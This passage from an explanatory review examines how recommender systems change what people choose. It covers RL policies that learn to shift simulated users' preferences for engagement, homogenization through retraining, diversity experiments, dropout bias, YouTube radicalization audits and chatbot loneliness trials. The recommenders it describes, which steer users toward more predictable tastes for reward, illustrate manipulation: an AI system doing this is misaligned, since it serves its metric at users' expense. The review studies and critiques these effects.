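| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The RL policy got the most engagement, but from simulated users who would not originally have wanted what it showed them. On the sum, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a better proxy for real value, it scored 35% worse than the myopic policy. The myopic policy scored 40% worse than the penalized RL policy.

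The 40% gap shows that the training worked, not that users were better off, because the researchers scored the penalized policy on the same sum they had trained it to maximise. The 35% figure is more informative because neither policy in that comparison had trained on the safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalized policy's loss of engagement as slight, but its engagement of 5.28 is lower than the myopic policy's and 30% below the ordinary RL policy's, a large enough drop for a company that sells advertising to notice.

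These scores rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody has for real people. When the researchers used the trained network's estimates instead, penalized and unpenalized RL ranked in the same order, but the unpenalized policy looked much better than it was. One version scored 7.17 by the network's estimates and 3.36 by the true preferences. An auditor using the estimates could therefore have told which policy was worse, but not how bad it was.

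### Susceptible by design

Both groups of researchers wrote the users' susceptibility into the simulation. In the news simulation, opposing articles make partisans click more on articles from their own side because a line of the program multiplies how often they click. Bail and colleagues' finding is about polarization, and it is an extra assumption that more polarized readers click more often. If opposing articles made people more moderate, the middle phase would only reduce clicks.

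Carroll and colleagues adapted their simulated users from an economic theory in which people adopt preferences they expect to be able to satisfy. They also made users choose more predictably in two regions of the circle, around 80° and, more strongly, around 270°. The recommender therefore gets the most reward by moving users to around 270°, which makes Russell's claim about predictable users an assumption of the simulation, not a finding. They say that they chose a set-up in which RL would act on its incentive to change users, and that not every real setting will be like that.

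The simulated users also can't leave. The partisan stays for all 30 recommendations, and Carroll's users must choose an item from every set. A real left-wing reader who got seven or eight right-wing articles in a row might well close the app, and a recommender with a long horizon would learn from that too.

The simulations support the claim that if a change in users' preferences earns more clicks, and the recommender can bring it about within its horizon, ordinary RL can find it without anyone intending it to. The result is nontrivial because the Q-learner had to discover a detour that reduced its immediate reward and use it in opposite directions for left and right users. But training on simulated users can't establish how often these conditions hold for real people.

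### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

The conditional claim matters in practice only if companies train recommenders on long-run rewards. Some have done so for years, usually in one part of a larger system. *Horizon* (2018), a paper on Facebook's RL software, describes how Facebook replaced a supervised model with deep Q-learning to decide whether to send certain push notifications. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live experiment on YouTube that scored videos on cumulative engagement over a limited number of days, whereas the site's ranker at the time was myopic.

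Notifications suit this approach because a bad policy soon annoys people. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that most recommender systems were short-sighted. They used RL to choose Twitter's notifications by planning several days ahead. With this longer horizon, the system sent fewer notifications, users opened a higher share of them, and engagement stayed the same.

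Lada, Liu and colleagues at Meta reported in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) that Facebook's feed ranking took account of discounted long-run value, including how a recommendation encourages people to post. In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Xu, Bhandari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to favour recommendations with higher long-term engagement. Their method beat the production system in an A/B test on a recommender that handles billions of impressions a day.

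*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of a full launch. It describes an RL system that YouTube introduced on the page where people watch videos and later on its Home and Shorts pages. Other models first predict short-term behaviour, such as whether a user will click and how long she will watch. RL trains only the small network that combines these predictions into a ranking. This network has roughly 10,000 parameters and learns continuously from the past few days of activity. The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%).

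Wu and colleagues also wrote that most deployed systems, including those of Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, ranked items with a hand-designed formula and set the formula's weights by automated search, a kind of outer loop.

Published work from 2025 and 2026 shows more experiments with RL but no general switch to it. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that RL raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% in a late 2024 test on 20% of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a much larger gain, a 15.81% rise in watches of ten seconds or more, from a test on 40 million users of a video platform. But its RL policy planned only to the end of the session and was compared with a greedy one-step policy.

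Recommenders that use RL don't always optimise long-term reward. According to Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, recent systems such as OneRec and OxygenREC instead use RL to align recommendations with a reward model. In one production test of this approach, reported in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), RL improved some of the reward-model scores but had no significant effect on the main engagement measures.

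Pinterest pursues long-term engagement mostly without RL, which Wang, Ryzner and colleagues say "remains difficult" to deploy (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026). They looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether people come back, such as saving images or following a chain of related ones, which the paper calls a "rabbit hole". They then trained supervised models to predict that behaviour and used the predictions to help rank content. Pinterest uses the method in its home feed, related images, search and notifications. One version raised successful sessions by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%.

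The latest detailed accounts from YouTube and Meta appear to date from 2024 and 2023, and either company may have changed its system since. Public evidence suggests that long-term objectives are common, but that long-horizon RL usually controls one component and looks ahead by a session or a few days. The tampering policy needed only 30 recommendations, and people can scroll past 30 videos in an evening, so the length of the horizon matters less than whether users' tastes can change within it.

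One of Pinterest's rewards comes close to encouraging such a movement. In a live experiment on the home feed, Wang and colleagues doubled the training weight of examples in which a user engaged with an image unlike any of her established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. They consider this a success, and users may well agree. The figure can't show whether those people acquired a new interest or the feed started showing them something they already liked.

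## How retraining on recommended choices makes people's choices more alike

The recommenders that tampered with simulated users had learned to look many steps ahead. A recommender that only predicts the next click can also change what people do, because it helps produce the data it learns from. Suppose a bookshop's website sells two equally good novels, and by luck the first ten customers buy six copies of one and four of the other. The site puts the better seller at the top of the page. Some later customers buy it because they see it first, and the site retrains on those sales. The novel's lead then grows, even though nobody's taste in fiction has changed and the site doesn't plan ahead.

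The site mistakenly treats sales as evidence of what people like without allowing for its own page's effect on those sales. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt call this *algorithmic confounding* in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). They simulated the loop of recommending and retraining, and found that people's choices became more alike (*homogenization*), by more than their tastes warranted.

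### A community with fixed tastes

In the simulation, 20 numbers describe each user's preferences and another 20 describe each item's attributes. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives a value between 0 and 1. The user's *utility* for the item, the benefit she would get from it, is a random draw very close to that value. Utilities stay fixed throughout a run, so users' tastes can't change.

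Before choosing, a user knows on average 98% of an item's utility. At each step she takes one item that she hasn't had before, the one with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × (the part of the utility she knows)

where n is the item's position in her list. This rule gives position a lot of influence. An item in second place has to look about 74% better than the top item to beat it, and an item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good.

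There are 100 users, and ten new items arrive at every step. The site mixes new items into everyone's list, which stands in for the things people find without a recommendation. Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders:

- **Popularity** gives everyone the same ranking, based on how many people have chosen each item.
- **Content filtering** matches an item's tags to the tastes it has learned for each user.
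- **Social filtering** recommends what a user's connections have chosen.
- **Matrix factorization** condenses the record of who chose what into a few numbers for each user and item, and uses them to predict further choices.
- **Random** puts the items in random order.
- **Ideal** ranks items by the user's true utilities, which no real system could know.

### Training once and training at every step

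The researchers ran each recommender on two schedules. On one, users saw only new items for 50 steps, then the recommender trained once and made recommendations for another 50. On the other, it started after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90, using all the choices so far. (The paper also mentions runs of 1,000 steps, but both schedules add up to 100.)

To measure homogenization, the researchers paired each user with the one most similar to her according to the recommender. They calculated the pair's *Jaccard index*, the number of items both users had chosen divided by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two users have chosen ten items each and four are the same, they have chosen 16 different items between them, so the index is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes ought to choose some of the same things, so the researchers compared each pair's index with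 its index under ideal recommendations.

With a single round of training, paired users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. With retraining at every step, the difference kept growing for every recommender except the random one. It also appeared when the researchers paired users at random. Recommending popular items made random pairs most alike, and content filtering had the smallest effect of the four realistic recommenders.

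The extra similarity brought no matching gain in utility. Under all the recommenders, users who got less utility than they would have from ideal recommendations tended to resemble their nearest neighbour more closely. Chaney and colleagues conclude that homogenization can push people with unusual tastes into choices that suit them less well. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish that the similarity caused the loss of utility, since a recommender that estimates someone's tastes badly could cause both.

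The two schedules differ in which items they can recommend, as well as in how many times the loop runs. A recommender that trains only at step 50 can recommend only the 500 items that exist by then, while one that keeps retraining can also recommend later arrivals. The ideal recommender has the same limit, so comparing against it corrects for some of this difference. A cleaner control would retrain just as often, but on choices that people had made without recommendations. In a related preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the data to offset the confounding. Under repeated training, this could both raise utility and reduce homogenization, which suggests that the confounded data were part of the problem.

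### Rebuilding the simulation

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (*T-RECS*, 2021) rebuilt the simulation with their own software, working only from the published description. They ran each recommender 400 times on each schedule, up from ten in the original. Their results didn't match the original ones exactly, but homogenization was again much greater with repeated training, and the random recommender again stayed close to the ideal one.

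The replication was not entirely independent of the original study. The original description was ambiguous about details such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first appearance, so Lucherini and colleagues tried many interpretations and chose the one whose results came closest to the original. They showed that the effect doesn't depend on one team's code, but they used the same assumptions about users, so they couldn't test how strongly real people respond to an item's position.

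They also added creators who make more of whatever people have just chosen. Each creator's output narrowed over time under every recommender, including the random one. The Jaccard index doesn't always capture the effect on users, because two people who follow different creators may share no items even as the creators' work becomes more similar. The researchers therefore measured the distance between users' average items, which grew larger than it did under the ideal recommender. They interpret this as homogenization, but a greater distance should mean users had become less alike.

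### When interests run to extremes

Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, instead assumed that seeing an item can change a user's interest in it, and asked when that interest would move without limit. They call such an interest *degenerate*. In their simplest model, each showing of an item changes the interest μ as follows:

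μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Here k sets how strongly the current interest feeds back on itself, and b is a constant added at each showing. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially, except from one exact starting point. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If two users both start with an interest of 1 and b is 0, then after 50 showings interest will be about 117 for a user whose k is 0.1 and about 0.005 for one whose k is −0.1, so the same recommendations can make one user obsessed and another bored.

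People's reactions vary, so Jiang and colleagues also analysed random changes in interest. Roughly, they proved that an interest will eventually pass any limit if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. This condition is weak. Even an interest that moves one step up or down on each coin toss meets it, and such an interest will move very far from its starting point but also keep returning to it.

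The theorem adds two conditions for interest to go to an extreme and stay there. No step can be larger than some fixed size, and once a user likes or dislikes something strongly enough, the average step must push her interest further in that direction by at least some fixed amount. A user who gets tired of things she has seen too often doesn't meet the second condition.

The result also assumes that the recommender shows the item infinitely often. This assumption can fail if the catalogue grows at least in proportion to time, because the recommender can then limit how many times it shows each item.

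In a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time, every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed to the five items that most strongly reinforced the user's interest. Random recommendations also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly. When a recommender had exact information about the user's interests, adding a little randomness sped up this change because it brought up items that reinforced interest faster, but adding more slowed it down.

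In this simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew the step sizes from a range centred on zero, so for about half the items, a click lowers the user's interest. By their own conditions, interest in those items should hover around the middle, yet they say that interest in every item must run to an extreme. They also point out that we usually don't know how people's interests really change, so we can't use the theorem to predict what will happen on a particular platform.

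The model has only one user, so it describes how one person's interests might narrow. Two people who start with different interests could go to different extremes and end up with less in common.

### One person's variety and differences between people

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each person's choices are now more varied, but all four people make the same choices. The reverse can also happen. If four listeners each play the same four songs equally often, and then each settles on a different favourite, each person's choices have narrowed and the listeners no longer have any songs in common. The total number of plays for each song needn't change.

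In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) used theoretical models and simulations to show that recommenders can introduce each person to new products and still lower the diversity of total sales. This happens because recommenders often send different people to the same products.

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) looked for this pattern in a randomized experiment at a large North American online retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. They compared customers who saw no recommendations with customers who saw either "people who viewed this also viewed" or "people who bought this also bought" suggestions. They measured sales concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every product sells equally well and approaches 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales.

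Sales became more concentrated on popular products with recommendations, especially those based on purchases. The variety of what an individual bought could stay the same or even rise. Customers explored new kinds of products, but similar customers explored the same ones. Niche products sold more copies but lost market share because sales of popular products grew faster. If a niche product goes from 10 sales to 12 while a hit goes from 100 to 150, the niche product's share of the two falls from 9% to 7%.

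### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the app's home screen offered each of them ten podcasts to try. A neural network chose the podcasts for roughly half the users, based on their music listening history and demographics. The others got the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country.

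Personalized suggestions raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.90%. The researchers measured the variety of each person's listening with *Shannon entropy*, which is 0 if all the listening is in one category and rises as it spreads over more categories. A half-and-half split between news and comedy gives 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalized suggestions. The differences between listeners were 5.96% greater.

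The 11.51% figure doesn't isolate the effect of personalization on variety, because personalization also led 36% more people to play a podcast, and these extra listeners may already have had narrower habits. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either set of suggestions, and still found a fall in variety. They couldn't tell how much of the fall came from personalized users playing podcasts that had fewer category tags.

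Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Lee and Hosanagar's retail study partly because they measured categories rather than sales. This can't be the main reason, because their Gini coefficient for podcasts also moved in the opposite direction to the retail result. It fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening became less concentrated on popular podcasts.

The comparison groups probably matter more, because personalization can make people more alike than no recommendations would, but less alike than a bestseller list would. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a popularity list that was the same for everyone in a demographic group. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the popularity recommender made random pairs of users most alike, so replacing it with a personalized one would have made them less alike there too.

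Neither experiment directly tests retraining. Spotify fixed both sets of suggestions in advance, and hid them once someone had played or followed a podcast. Lee and Hosanagar compared having recommendations with having none, and that comparison can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of having recommendations. A direct test would give separate groups of customers the same kind of recommender, then retrain it on recommended choices in some groups and on unprompted choices in others.

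### Music that people choose for themselves

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They mapped songs so that those often appearing in the same playlists were close together, then measured how widely each user's listening was spread across the map. For most users, the music they searched for or played from their own collections was more varied than the music from radio stations, personalized playlists and editors' playlists. Between July 2018 and July 2019, users whose listening became more varied tended to shift away from those stations and playlists.

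These are correlations, and people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. The measure also covers only the variety of each person's listening, so it can't show whether listeners were becoming more alike.

Measuring variety by how little people repeat what they listen to reverses the ranking. *Follow the guides* (2021) used this measure on a music platform and found the least variety among users who relied most on their own choices. They used the platform as a library and replayed what they already knew. For example, someone who alternates between one funk song and one Gregorian chant all month has wide-ranging taste on Anderson's measure but a very repetitive listening history.

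At similar levels of activity, people with more varied listening were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year and up to 35 points more likely to move from the free version to a subscription. Anderson and colleagues don't claim that variety caused these differences. If it did, a recommender optimized for longer-term results could do better by keeping people's listening varied, just as it could by avoiding clickbait.

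Recent work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes the empirical findings on diversity as often conflicting. This is to be expected, because studies use so many different measures and comparison groups.

### Similar choices without similar tastes

More similar choices don't show that people's tastes have changed. In Chaney and colleagues' study, users' choices became more alike even though their tastes were fixed, because the recommender changed which items they saw first.

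Researchers can test whether recommendations have a lasting effect by taking them away. In the eleven weeks after the Spotify experiment, the differences between the two groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that short exposure to personalized suggestions didn't have a lasting effect on what people sought out. But Spotify gave the personalized suggestions to everyone in late May, which would have made the groups more similar anyway.

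Among people who played podcasts from other parts of the app during the experiment, the variety of what they played there was 3.31% lower in the personalized group. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences, but people may also have found a podcast through the suggestions and later gone to their library to play another episode.

Confounded data can also make a recommender look better than it is. Chaney and colleagues point out that tests on past choices favour recommenders similar to the one that influenced those choices. If the bookshop has spent a year steering customers towards one novel, a model that recommends the novel will predict that year's sales well, even if many customers would have preferred the other one. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record which recommender was running when people made each choice, so that analysts have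 some chance of separating its influence from what people wanted.

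## Changed users or different users

Even a platform that records which recommender was running may not be comparing the same people over time. Its approval rate, like the news app's click rate, can rise because users have come to like the platform more or because some who disliked it have left.

### Two ways to reach 70%

Suppose 60% of an app's users approve of what it shows them 80% of the time. The other 40%, the critics, approve only 40% of the time. The average approval rate is

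0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

Now suppose half the critics leave. Critics then make up 25% of the remaining users, so the average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70, even though nobody has changed their mind. If instead everyone stays and the critics come to approve 55% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70, so the company's dashboard looks the same in both cases.

An analyst who knows each group's share of users and its approval rate at both dates can split the change into two parts:

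change in mean = Σ (new share × change in rate) + Σ (change in share × old rate)

If half the critics leave, the rate part is 0 and the share part is 0.15 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. If all the critics stay and come to like the app more, the rate part is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 and the share part is 0.

The split is less clear if half the critics leave and those who stay approve 55% of the time. The average rises by 0.0975, and the formula attributes 0.0375 of that to rates and 0.06 to shares. It's equally valid to weight the changes in rates by the old shares and the changes in shares by the new rates, which attributes 0.06 to rates and 0.0375 to shares. Whether most of the rise came from people changing therefore depends on which version the analyst picked.

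A worse problem is that the critics' 40% is itself an average. Half of them may have approved 25% of the time all along, and the other half 55%. If the harsher half leaves, the remaining critics approve 55% of the time, and the formula again attributes 0.0375 to changed rates, although no individual has changed. To rule this out, the analyst has to follow individuals.

### People who stay but stop giving feedback

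Users can also stop rating an app while they continue to use it. Suppose 700 of a chatbot's 1,000 users like its answers and 300 don't. If one in ten of each group presses a thumbs button, the company gets 70 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, an approval rate of 70%. If the unhappy users decide complaining is pointless and only one in twenty of them still presses the button, the company gets 70 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down, an approval rate of 82%. All 1,000 people still use the chatbot, and their opinions of it haven't changed.

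Munger and Phillips (2022) note in *Right-Wing YouTube* that most people don't use the like and dislike buttons on any website. Because so few people give feedback, a small change in who gives it can change the average a lot.

### What each kind of study can separate

| Design | What it compares | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Averages for whoever is present | Whether people changed or different people turned up |
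| Panel | The same people at several dates | Whether the system caused the change |
| Randomized exposure | People assigned to different versions of a system | The effect on people who drop out, and effects that take longer than the study |
| Automated accounts | What a system shows to accounts with the same history that then behave differently | Whether seeing it changes anyone |

A snapshot of users can even suggest the opposite of how each of them changed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes simulations of users who rely on a recommender to different degrees. At the end of a run, those who relied on it more could appear to consume a wider variety of items. But at any fixed level of reliance, each user's consumption narrowed over time. Anthropic similarly cautions that a rising trend in its own chatbot data may reflect a change in the mix of users.

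Dropout can bias both panels and randomized trials. In the week-long part of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after their daily sessions with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so the comparison between the groups matters more than the fall itself. On most days the chatbot users were less lonely than the controls, but the researchers analysed only people who completed all seven days. If those who got nothing out of the chatbot were more likely to quit, the comparison overstates its benefit.

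Analysts can calculate how much the missing people could matter. In the approval example, the users who stay are 80% of the original group and approve 70% of the time. If those who left would now approve of nothing, the average for all the original users would be 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. If they would approve of everything, it would be 0.76. The true average lies between these bounds, but so does the original 0.64, so analysts can't tell from the data whether approval among the original users went up or down.

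The width of this range equals the share of people who left, so if 2% leave, the range is only two percentage points wide. The range narrows if we assume that the people who left would approve no more often than the critics who stayed. The upper bound then falls to 0.64, so approval can't have risen. The assumption is plausible for people who left in disgust, but the data can't confirm it.

### Following YouTube's commenters

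The debate over whether YouTube radicalizes its viewers is largely about study design. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, covers seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. That count doesn't settle much, because a study can find that recommendations lead to extreme videos without showing that following them changed anyone.

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used public comments to follow people over several years. They collected 72 million comments from 349 channels and compared three political communities with mainstream media channels:

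- The **Alt-right** openly promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate.
- The **Alt-lite** flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies embracing them.
- The **Intellectual Dark Web** is a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ.

The researchers identified people who had commented only on the two milder communities in a given period, then checked whether they later commented on Alt-right videos. About 12% of the 2017 group had done so by 2018, compared with roughly 5% of those who had commented only on media channels. About 40% of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder communities.

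This is better evidence than a growing overlap between audiences, because it shows that the same accounts started commenting on more extreme channels. New users who commented on everything could produce an overlap on their own. But the 12% doesn't match the researchers' own counts. The 2017 group contained 1.25 million people, and they put the number who moved at more than 60,000, which is closer to 5%. The difference presumably arises because the percentages cover only people the researchers managed to track, which would leave out anyone who lost interest in politics and stopped commenting.

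Comments are also a poor measure of what people watch. Someone who had watched both kinds of channel for years, but didn't comment on the more inflammatory kind until 2018, would look like a convert. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether comments signalled agreement, and found that only 5 of 900 randomly chosen comments could be read as criticism of the video. That makes it more likely that the commenters were sympathetic, but it doesn't show when they became so.

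The evidence about the algorithm is much weaker, as the researchers acknowledge. They collected recommendations for a few months in 2019 without logging in, so YouTube couldn't personalize the recommendations. A simulated visitor who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations reached an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for video recommendations.

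### An audience that was already there

Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers of far-right videos already held far-right views but had little to watch that matched them. YouTube made such videos easy to produce and find, so these people started watching them. On this account, they would have done so even if their politics had stayed the same.

In support of this, Munger and Phillips found that views of Alt-lite and Alt-right channels had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube began demoting far-right content in January 2019. Views fell even though those channels were uploading more videos, while mainstream conservative channels kept or increased their views. If the recommender had been steadily converting people, the far-right audience should have kept growing. Munger and Phillips present this explanation as a hypothesis that fits the trends, and say that far-right videos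 may still radicalize some of their keenest viewers.

Munger and Phillips's data include a real example of selection. Comments per view stayed high on the far-right channels even as views declined, and the two researchers think the people still watching were probably the most committed. Someone who judged these channels by comments per view could have missed that casual viewers were leaving.

In *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"* (2019), Horta Ribeiro replied to an early draft. He pointed out that YouTube had banned the Alt-right channels ranked first, third and fifth by views, so the bans and a move to other sites might explain the decline. He also argued that supply and demand can't explain why people moved from milder channels to extreme ones. He warned that his team's failure to find a strong effect of the algorithm wasn't evidence that there was none.

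The point about bans is good, but the migration data don't rule out Munger and Phillips's account. Someone persuaded by the milder channels would have the same comment history as someone who switched when videos closer to his views appeared. The Alt-right channels had also published relatively few of their videos before 2016, so in earlier years a sympathizer had less to comment on. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what people believed before they started watching.

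### Browsing records

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, which avoided the problem with comments. The number of people who mainly watched far-right news fell slightly after a peak at the end of 2016, but far-right videos rose from 0.17% to 0.30% of all YouTube viewing time.

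This is the same ambiguity as in the approval example. The committed viewers may have started watching more, or heavier viewers may have replaced lighter ones. The records could in principle show which happened, but the published trends are averages for groups whose membership changed every month.

The researchers looked for signs that recommendations were responsible and found few:

- Far-right videos were no more common late in a long viewing session than early in it.
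- About 36% of views of far-right videos came directly after another YouTube video, a slightly lower share than for left-leaning videos (40%). About 41% came from other websites.
- People who mainly watched far-right news on YouTube were three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites elsewhere.

None of these findings is decisive. A session lasts an evening at most, so it can't reveal a change that takes months. The last finding fits people who already held their political views before they came to YouTube, but people whom YouTube had radicalized would probably visit far-right sites too.

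Referral figures can understate or overstate the effect of recommendations. The homepage accounted for another 8% of far-right views, and its videos are also recommendations. But people often click on a recommendation for something they would have found anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. If she would otherwise have searched for a hat, the recommendation didn't cause her visit to that page.

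### Bots with a real person's history

To measure a recommender's effect on what a person watches, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without it. Automated accounts can supply part of that comparison. The simplest ones start with no viewing history, and *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that audits using them probably underestimate the problem, because the recommender has no history on which to base personalized suggestions. The paper's own bots watched videos first, to trigger the feedback loop that real users experience. However, a bot that clicks on whatever YouTube suggests can only show where the suggestions lead, and real people might have chosen something just as extreme without them.

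Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave their bots the histories of 125 real people, most of them far-right viewers. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three chose from YouTube's suggestions. Of those three, one took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar and one took a random video from the homepage.

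On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate's. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar stopped suggesting far-right content, but a little remained on the homepage after 90.

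The researchers call the gap between the copying bot and the others the user's "preference", and conclude that viewing on YouTube mostly reflects what people want. The experiment doesn't fully justify the word "preference", because the real person's history already includes videos that YouTube recommended, and years of recommendations may have shaped what she wanted. If YouTube had made her more extreme by 2021, the method would count that as part of her preference. Replaying a person's history can show what the recommender offers someone like her now, but not whether its recommendations change people's opinions, because a bot has no opinions.

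The study is also limited to desktop viewing after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and its bots packed several months of activity into two or three days.

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) suggest how bot audits of YouTube's recommendations and studies of people's browsing records could both be right. In their simulation, blindly following recommendations leads to niche, extreme content. But most simulated users get little from such content and rarely choose it, which can lead the recommender to show it less.

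### Assigning the recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured opinions directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of the YouTube interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants saw a first video on gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were evenly split. In the fourth, the researchers assigned people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

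The experiment assigned recommendations at random, so neither group was more partisan to begin with. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they spent on the site, but did not detectably polarize their attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. Researchers can test longer exposure by randomizing people's actual feeds, as they have done on X.

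Together, these studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations after 2019 were turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists. They leave open whether the recommender had a bigger effect before 2019, when few researchers were collecting the right data, and whether it slowly changed a small minority of viewers.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Randomization only settles questions about what researchers randomize. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use that assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Differences between these groups can therefore show the effect of the kind of chatbot or conversation, though dropout could bias the comparison.

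The trial found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to be lonelier and to socialize less with other people. This is only a correlation, because the trial didn't randomly assign daily usage time. Lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot. If they average 30 minutes a day and everyone else averages 10, the heavy users will be lonelier even if the chatbot affects no one.

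Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would only partly help, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking to the chatbot every night.

Comparing heavy users across the assigned groups can still mean comparing different kinds of people, even though the original groups were comparable. If an engaging voice keeps casual users talking for longer, the heavy users in that group will include people who would have been light users of a text chatbot.

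A trial could instead randomly encourage some people to use the chatbot more and others to use it less. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a simpler trial in which researchers assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do a task without AI, and monitored whether they did so each day. That design can test whether being assigned to chat makes people lonelier on average, but researchers would also have to assign the amount of use to show whether two hours a day is worse than ten minutes.

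### When the critics leave for good

Selection makes it harder to measure how a system changes people, but it is also one of the system's effects. If an app drives away half its critics, it will learn from the clicks and ratings of the users who remain. The critics who left no longer add their objections to the training data, so there is less pressure to fix what annoyed them.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) models this process. Each group of users has a *loss*, which measures how badly the system serves it. The higher a group's loss, the fewer of its members stay for the next round. New users also arrive, and the system then retrains to minimise the average loss over its current users.

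A simplified example shows how this can escalate. Suppose a newsletter has 600 readers who want no sport in it and 400 who want only sport, and no new readers arrive. The loss for each reader is the squared difference between the share of sport she wants and the share she gets. The average loss is lowest when the newsletter's share of sport equals the share of sports fans among its readers, so the newsletter starts with 40% sport. The loss is then 0.4² = 0.16 for readers who want no sport and 0.6² = 0.36 for the fans.

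In one of their simulations, Hashimoto and colleagues set the fraction of users who stay at e^(−loss). By that rule, 85% of the first group stay and 70% of the fans. The fans are now 35% of the readers, so the next issue contains 35% sport, which suits them even less. After three rounds, about 415 of the 600 are left and 111 of the 400 fans. The average loss has fallen by almost a third, from 0.24 to 0.17, so the newsletter has improved by its own measure, although no reader's tastes have changed and nearly half the readers have left.

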